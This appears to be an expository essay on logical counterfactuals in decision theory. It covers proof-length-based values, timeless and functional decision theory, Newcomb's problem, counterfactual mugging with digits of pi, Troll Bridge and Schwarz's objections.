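*Counterfactual Induction* replaces conditional prices with values that depend on how quickly a supposition leads to a contradiction. Let A be a finite set of statements, possibly including a false one. The obvious definition for the value of φ in the imagined situation is

V_A(φ) = (length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from A and φ) / (length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from A alone)

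Suppose A consists of the needed axioms, the description of a program that prints a certain digit of pi, and the false claim that the digit is a 7. Suppose also that the shortest proof of a contradiction from A takes 100,000 symbols, because it has to compute the digit. If we add "the program doesn't print 7", we can prove a contradiction in 2,000 symbols, because A already says that the program prints the digit and that the digit is a 7. The added statement therefore gets the value 2,000/100,000 = 0.02. If we add "the program prints 7" instead, there is no such shortcut, and the value stays near 1. So the definition gives sensible values even though A is inconsistent.

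However, the values of a statement and its negation don't generally add up to 1. Suppose it would take more than 100,000 symbols to settle whether some remote digit of e is even. Neither the claim that it is even nor the negation of that claim shortens the contradiction, so both get the value 1. A market that had to match these values could never reach a stable price.

The post therefore treats the ratio as an upper limit, with a slightly altered denominator, and allows any assignment of values between 0 and 1 that meets four further conditions:

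- Statements that are equivalent given A, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone, have the same value.
- The values of a statement and its negation sum to 1.
- A itself has value 1.
- The value of "φ or ψ" is at most the value of φ plus the value of ψ.

In the example, "the program doesn't print 7" has a value of at most about 0.02, so "the program prints 7" has a value of at least about 0.98. If A contains no contradiction, anything that A refutes gets the value 0, as it should.

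Unlike conditional prices, these answers are stable, because the length of a shortest proof doesn't depend on how much the reasoner has computed. After she computes the digit and finds a 4, the shortest contradiction from A is as long as it was before, and the limit of 0.02 still applies. Her estimate of the lengths may change if she finds a shorter proof. The answers also reflect proved connections, provided the proofs are short, so the method has some of the advantages of both the frozen and the rebuilt model.

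It gives up ordinary probability. The post describes four events, exactly one of which happens, and assigns the value 1/2 to every statement that the event that happens is in a particular set of one, two or three of them. This satisfies the conditions on sums and on negations. The four statements about sets of three events have a total value of 2. But under any probability distribution their prices total 3, because each event belongs to three of the four sets. A trader who sells one share of each therefore receives $3 for shares valued at $2, a gain of $1 whatever distribution the market picks. So the market has to use prices that aren't a probability distribution either.

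A statement can also have a lower value than another statement that implies it, because the proof of the implication takes up space. The post says that the market's prices can be made to avoid this. It hadn't shown that the last of the four conditions is always compatible with the others, and asked readers for counterexamples. The method also doesn't cover every supposition. A reply under the post concedes that A can't be something that can be refuted using only the rules for "and", "or" and "not". *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* finds a further limit in a related system of values. If the supposition leads to a contradiction within some fixed length, every value has to stay a certain distance from 0 and 1, so the reasoner can never be fully confident of any consequence.

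These values can't simply replace probabilities in a causal model. Pearl's formula calculates an outcome's probability by adding up the probabilities of the exogenous variable settings in which it occurs. If those settings were the four events in the example, each with value 1/2, an outcome that occurs in three of them would have a probability of 3/2.

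## Using the model to make decisions

An agent that compares its options has to consider actions it won't take. If the agent is a deterministic program, its code and inputs fix its choice, just as the definition of pi fixes the 87,653rd digit. Until the agent finishes calculating its choice, that choice is an uncomputed fact, and the agent can compare its options by performing surgery on that fact.

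### The agent's output as a variable

Yudkowsky builds timeless decision theory on this step. In an ordinary causal model, surgery on an action removes every arrow into it, so the action looks uncaused. But people predict each other's choices all the time, knowing for example that a passer-by is more likely to pick up a $50 bill than a $1 bill. Yudkowsky therefore represents a decision as the output of an abstract computation, like the product that two calculators both display. Arrows lead from this node to every physical process that carries out the computation, including the agent's own action and any simulation of the agent.

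To decide, the agent sets the node to each possible output in turn, calculates the expected utility (the sum of the outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability), and returns the output with the highest expected utility.

Yudkowsky's main example is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. A Predictor puts $1,000 in box A. It puts $1 million in box B if it has forecast that the agent will take only box B, and otherwise leaves B empty. The agent may then take B alone or both boxes. If one forecast in a thousand is wrong, setting the node to "only B" gives $1 million with probability 0.999, for an expected gain of $999,000. Setting it to "both" gives $1,000 plus a 0.001 chance of the million, for an expected gain of $2,000, so the agent takes only box B.

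Causal decision theory, which Soares and Fallenstein describe as the academic standard, performs the surgery on the physical act instead. The Predictor has already filled the boxes, so the act can't change what is in them. Whatever probability the agent gives to the million being there, it expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes.

All but one of the worlds that a timeless agent imagines contradict logic, because its calculation has only one output. Yudkowsky accepts this, but argues that the agent doesn't yet know which worlds are contradictory, even if it can guess, as long as more thinking might change its mind. By contrast, a causal agent who knows that the Predictor ran an exact simulation of it imagines taking one box while the simulation takes two, which it can see is impossible.

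He also argues that a timeless agent, unlike a causal agent, can check its predictions by trying the other action once out of curiosity. A causal agent that has seen box B full on 63 of 100 past occasions might expect $631,000 from taking both boxes, but it would get $1,000. Yudkowsky has the causal theorist reply that the proper test is for some outside force that the Predictor didn't foresee to press the button for "only B". The agent would then find B empty, as causal theory predicts. Both experiments would come out as their supporters expect, because the curious agent changes the output of its computation, while the outside force changes only the physical act.

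### An opponent who copies the agent

The choice of variable matters in the same way in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

In the example from Soares and Fallenstein, the opponent copies the agent's move 80% of the time and otherwise makes the opposite move. His move depends on the agent's algorithm and on an independent random variable. Let q be the probability of copying. Surgery on the agent's output gives

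- cooperate: 2q + 0(1 − q) = 2q
- defect: 1q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q

With q = 0.8, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. The two are equal when q = 0.75, and below that the agent should defect.

Now suppose the modeller gives the opponent's move its own exogenous variable, with probability p of cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so defecting is always worth 1 more. Many decision theorists accept this result even against a perfect copy, arguing that the agent does better by defecting whatever the other player does. Soares and Fallenstein reply that the two players' moves can't differ, so the comparison relies on outcomes the agent knows are impossible.

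As with the forecast that matches a computation 80% of the time, the probabilities don't determine the arrow's direction. If each player cooperates half the time, the same 80% agreement could arise because the opponent copies the agent or because the agent copies the opponent.

| Graph | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent runs the agent's algorithm | 2 | 1 |
| The opponent copies the agent 80% of the time | 1.6 | 1.4 |
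| The agent copies the opponent 80% of the time | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, surgery cuts the arrow from the opponent to the agent, so the opponent still cooperates with probability 1/2.

A correlation can also come from a common cause, and then the agent should ignore it. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene makes people more likely to chew gum and also to die of throat abscesses, although gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Suppose half the population has the gene, and 90% of carriers and 10% of the others chew gum. The death rate is 80.9% conditional on chewing and 19.8% conditional on not chewing, so an agent that conditions on its own action, as in evidential decision theory, avoids gum. Surgery on the decision leaves the chance of having the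 gene at one-half. The death rates are then 48.5% with gum and 55% without, so the agent chews.

### Why the graphical version is unfinished

In Soares and Fallenstein's graphical theory, the agent performs surgery on the node for its whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. It evaluates every policy, picks the one with the highest expected utility, and takes the action that policy assigns to its actual observation.

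They show the difference with a blackmailer who can predict an agent perfectly from its source code. He can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if he is sure the agent will pay. An agent that compares its actions after the virus is out will pay, because this saves $50 million. An agent that compares policies finds that paying costs it $100 million and refusing costs nothing, because the blackmailer never releases the virus against an agent that refuses.

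Soares and Fallenstein call the theory unfinished because they have no method for drawing the graph or working out how a change in the agent's node should spread through it. One difficulty is recognising copies of the agent and programs that roughly imitate it. Another is that a graph that treats the agent's output as a single node leaves out its hardware, so it cannot show that some actions might take more computing and make the agent overheat.

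Their second version does without a graph. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst, searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that some policy leads to each one, and adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. The proof has to locate every copy of the agent, however the environment contains them. This method fails when outcomes are uncertain, since there may be no proof that any policy leads to a particular outcome. It can also misjudge other programs. Suppose High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and a program always chooses Low. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't choose Med. Since a false "if" clause implies anything, it also proves that if the program chooses Med, it gets 3. If the search checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

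The result can be odd even when the proofs are sound. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein describe, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount she wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. A human player has heard that her opponent, the agent, is a powerful predictor, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. It treats her number as a settled fact, although she chose it because of what she believed about such agents. Whether her number should change under surgery on the agent's policy is another question about the graph.

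### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

In the problems so far, the agent's output is the main uncomputed fact. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* adds a second, a digit of pi. Omega, an honest being that can predict the agent, announces that the 10,000th decimal of pi is an 8. Because the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 if the digit were even.

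Suppose the agent fixed its policy before it knew the digit, when it gave each parity a probability of 1/2. The policy of paying is worth

1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent knows that the digit is an 8, paying simply loses $100. So an agent with a frozen prior pays, and an agent that updates on the digit refuses.

If Omega had picked the position at random, this would be an ordinary bet on a coin, since about half the digits of pi are odd. With a fixed position, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if a particular digit had the opposite parity. Suppose Omega uses the next digit, a 5, and the agent's program calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. If Omega runs this program, it pays, because the digit is odd. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* proposes that Omega instead replace the parity test in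 the code with the answer "even" and run the altered program. That version doesn't pay, so the agent doesn't get the $10,000.

A commenter on the post objects that this answer is arbitrary. Anyone can check what a program does when told that the digit is even by running it on that input, but the commenter argues that there is no objective fact about what it would do if the digit were even. The result therefore depends on how Omega's code works, and an agent that knew the code would rewrite itself to get the answer it wanted. The reply is that the surgery is clear when all the agent's knowledge of the digit comes from one procedure. It becomes harder as the fact affects more of the agent's reasoning, and would be very hard for a fact such as whether 1 is even.

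The difficulty can also arise with a digit when the agent checks its work. Suppose the agent computes the digit by two formulas and pays only if both results are even. It refuses if Omega alters only the first result and pays if Omega alters both.

Another comment gives a reason to pay that doesn't involve an impossible world. When the parity test returns "even", the agent can't tell whether the digit really is even or whether the agent is the altered copy that Omega is testing. If it gives each possibility probability 1/2, paying costs $100 in the first case and earns $10,000 in the second, so the expected gain is again $4,950.

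### Which prior to freeze

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* gives the main argument for keeping the old prior. Suppose an agent has to write a program to face Omega in its place. The agent can't compute the digit, but the program will be able to. The agent has to decide now whether the program should pay, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any agent that bets on digits of pi would accept. So an agent that doesn't want to act differently from a program it would write must keep using its old probabilities after it has computed the digit.

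The post itself raises the concern that this proves too much. To an agent that has finished the calculation, the digit may be as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, and it seems strange to keep making sacrifices for worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. One commenter suggests that easy facts are different because no agent was ever uncertain whether 1 equals 1, so no agent would have committed to pay on that basis.

On this view the prior should already include whatever is easy to compute, but then someone has to decide what counts as easy. If the prior gives probability r to an odd digit, paying is worth

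$10,000r − $100(1 − r) = $10,100r − $100

which is positive when r is more than 1/101. An agent that froze its prior at r = 1/2 pays. If it had first run a fairly reliable program that reported an even digit, and r had dropped to 0.005, the policy of paying would lose about $50 on average.

Another commenter doubts that the argument for ordinary coins carries over to logical facts. If a coin lands tails, the agent learns which possible world it is in, but its list of possible worlds stays the same. If the agent computes a digit, it learns that some worlds on the list were never possible, so it should value its whole strategy differently. The commenter doesn't know how to balance the two points of view but leans towards refusing to pay.

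An agent can also freeze its prior too early. To see any value in paying, it has to know that Omega's program contains a copy of it, which may take a long calculation to discover. If it froze its model before that, the model has no arrow from its own policy to Omega's payment, and paying looks like losing $100 for nothing when the digit is even. As with 678 × 987 and 987 × 678, the best time to freeze is after the agent has learned how the facts are related and before it has learned their values.

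Soares and Fallenstein found the same dependence on timing in causal decision theory. Suppose a causal agent will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself and can rewrite its own code. Before the copying, it changes itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. After the copying, its changes no longer affect the copy, so it leaves its code alone and defects. In general, a causal agent that rewrites itself does well in such problems if they begin after the rewrite, but badly if they began before it.

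Omega might also have chosen an even digit on purpose to collect the $100. The usual reply is that Omega decides to run the game without regard to the digit, but the agent needn't be sure of this. If it assigns probability c to Omega being a cheat who always picks an even digit, paying has an expected value of $4,950(1 − c) − $100c, which stays positive until c reaches about 98%.

Nobody has turned any of this into a general rule. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists the lack of updatelessness for computations as one obstacle. The other is that an agent can't observe the results of actions it doesn't take, so an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between $5 and $10 may not learn to take the $10.

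### Troll Bridge

An agent can also go wrong by reasoning about its own output too carefully. The agent that judges actions by what it can prove refuses to cross the troll's bridge, because it proves that crossing would blow it up. *Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, doesn't fault the agent for refusing, since the bridge is safe only if the agent's logic is consistent, which the agent can't prove. But the agent should be uncertain about what would happen if it crossed, rather than sure of disaster.

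The post then gives a version in which the agent weighs probabilities and the refusal itself is a mistake. This agent gives probability 0 to anything that logic refutes. It follows three rules:

1. If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses.
2. If its probability of not crossing is 0, it doesn't cross.
3. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, conditional on that action, and stays put if they are equal.

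The first two rules, known as the chicken rule, stop the agent from proving what it will do. Without them, it could reject a good action based on a proof that holds only because the agent rejects that action, like the program that took five dollars instead of ten. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. The agent gets −10 if the bridge explodes, +10 for crossing safely, and 0 for staying put.

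Suppose the agent can prove that crossing gives −10, but it crosses anyway. It can't have crossed to maximize expected utility, because staying put gives 0. So it must have crossed under the first rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if the agent can prove that crossing gives −10, crossing does give −10. The agent can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing gives −10, and it stays put.

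The argument works just as well if the loss from an explosion is only 0.000001. Someone who was 99% sure that the bridge would hold would value crossing at about 9.9 and cross. The agent doesn't assign crossing that value because, whatever probability it started with, it is certain that crossing would end in an explosion.

Crossing the bridge now and then as a random experiment doesn't help, because the troll can treat that as another bad reason to cross. An agent that relies on a logical inductor might cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop.

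A commenter thinks the agent's reasoning is sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The post's author replies that a chess player considering a move has to work out its consequences without assuming that she must have gone mad to play it. Otherwise she might avoid a move only because it looks mad, and it would look mad only because she avoids it. The author also objects that the agent seems to believe it can make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing the bridge.

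*Troll Bridge* compares the problem to one with the same structure as the gum example. In that problem, a hidden fault makes the agent more likely to cross and also makes crossing dangerous, just as the gene makes both chewing and abscesses more likely. Surgery on the agent's output avoids the mistake in both cases. If the agent assigns probability 0.99 to arithmetic being consistent, crossing the original bridge has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

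### Counterfactuals that may depart from proofs

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* looks for an agent that can cross the bridge without anyone first drawing it a causal graph. On the permissive view, the agent can cross because it is allowed to expect +10 from crossing even after proving that crossing is bad.

Besides the Dutch book, the post gives an objection to this view that concerns learning. In a small version of Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1, and the other holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to leave the $1. Let P be the probability that the agent leaves it. The first hypothesis is that the boxes' contents don't depend on the choice, so leaving the $1 is worth $10P and taking both boxes is worth $1 more. The second is that leaving the $1 is worth $10 and taking both is worth $1. If P is 1/2, the first hypothesis predicts $5 for leaving the $1 and $6 for taking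 both, while the second hypothesis's prediction is correct whichever action the agent takes.

This doesn't refute the first hypothesis. After the agent leaves the $1 and receives $10, someone who holds that hypothesis concludes that taking both boxes would have paid $11, and nothing contradicts this because the agent didn't take both. Traders who bet that taking both would have paid $1 never collect. If the market cancelled all bets on actions that the agent didn't take, the rival hypothesis would win.

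These bets are conditional, and ordinary conditional prices respond to proofs, so the bridge problem returns. The post's middle position, in which conditional and counterfactual expectations agree but the agent doesn't calculate one from the other, would avoid this. Suppose an agent's counterfactual expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If it proved that crossing gives −10, its conditional expectation for crossing would drop, but its counterfactual expectation needn't. It would still cross, for a good reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. The proof then fails, the conditional expectation stays at 10, and the bookmaker has no difference between the two expectations to exploit.

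A troll could punish every agent whose two expectations would differ in the imagined case. The post argues that this would no longer be a dilemma, because the troll would be punishing everyone who doesn't follow evidential decision theory, and evidential agents don't cross either. The post's author expects none of the proposals to handle counterfactual mugging.

### Objections to supposing the impossible

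Functional decision theory evaluates an option by supposing that the agent's decision function returns it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a response to a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, that there are no good models of how to suppose a mathematical falsehood. Like Williamson, he cites proofs by contradiction. If supposing works as it does in these proofs, then falsely supposing that the function takes both boxes implies that box B is empty and also that it contains a million dollars.

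Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities still obey the laws of probability. After supposing the falsehood, the agent is presumably still certain of the axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms imply that the supposition is false, but the agent no longer gives its negation probability 1. A causal model avoids this inconsistency because the axioms aren't among its variables, and the agent can still use it to calculate an expected utility.

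His most practical objection concerns what to hold fixed when we suppose that the agent's function gives a different answer to one of its many decision problems. Suppose that defecting in problem 1 gains 1, defecting in problem 2 loses 5, and the agent would cooperate in both. If we hold fixed its answer to problem 2, it should defect in problem 1. If we instead hold fixed the fact that it gives the same answer to both, defecting in problem 1 means defecting in problem 2 as well, for a net loss of 4. We face the same choice with two decimals of pi and the fact that their parities differ, but here the choice determines what the agent does.

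Schwarz also rejects some of the theory's advice. Suppose someone can avoid a ruinous scandal by paying a blackmailer $1, and the blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay. Under functional decision theory, she should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that she is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. The theory recommends refusing only if the blackmailer is accurate enough. If the scandal would cost her $1,000 and he misjudges people with probability e, a policy of paying costs $(1 − e) on average and a policy of refusing costs $1,000e, so refusing is better only if e is below 1/1,001. Even then, if he misjudges her, she loses $1,000 to save $1.

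A defender of the theory replies that the victim can't assume she is real. She may be the hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction, and her decision helps to determine which one she is. The comment about Omega's altered copy uses the same idea. Schwarz responds that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. Children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably not have been born, so it advises him to have them. Schwarz concludes that followers of the theory have much worse lives in this case than causal agents. One commenter calls the case inconsistent, since the first ancestor would have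 had no reason to have children. Schwarz replies that he meant the father's choice only as probable evidence, so the situation is possible.

### Doing without impossible worlds

Schwarz asks why the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. It could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who cooperates here", which is true of some agents and false of others. Against an exact copy, this gives the same advice as surgery on the abstract node, because the copy would be the same kind of agent. But the agent can't also hold its own source code fixed, because it could work out from the code that it isn't that kind of agent.

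One way to develop this idea is to treat the agent's source code as dependent on its policy. Suppose a robot reads its code, A, and then turns left. If it had turned right, its programmers would have written some other code, B, and it would have read B. This counterfactual requires a different past, but it doesn't contradict logic.

But the nearest possible world where the robot has different code may differ in ways unrelated to its choice. Suppose the robot has learned from long experience that turning left pays $10 and turning right pays $5. It considers the worlds in which a robot turns right after that experience. If a tenth of them are strange worlds where turning right pays $100, the expected payment for turning right is 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $5 = $14.50, so the robot turns right. The defence is that surgery has an equally strange consequence, since it keeps a program designed to maximise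 money and supposes that it chooses $5. A robot that finds itself turning right should conclude that it isn't such a program. The critic replies that this may be true but doesn't affect what turning right pays.

Jessica Taylor's counterfactual nonrealism, which *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* also discusses, gives up the idea that there is any fact about what would have happened. Until the agent acts, it is uncertain which action it will take, so it can treat "if I turn right, then I get $5" as an ordinary conditional and choose on that basis. Afterwards, someone who has run the code knows that the robot turned left. For her, this conditional and every other with the same "if" clause are true only because that clause is false. Whether the robot chose well therefore depends on who is judging and how much she has computed. This view also needs something like the chicken rule to keep the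 agent from proving its own action too early, so the troll can exploit it.

The modeller can keep the worlds with different code close to the actual one by adding a single exception to the robot's program A, so that it turns right in this situation and is otherwise unchanged. This removes the strange worlds without contradicting logic, and it resembles Pearl's surgery on a single variable. But a program that crosses a bridge only because of an added exception crosses for a bad reason, and a troll could blow up the bridge in response.
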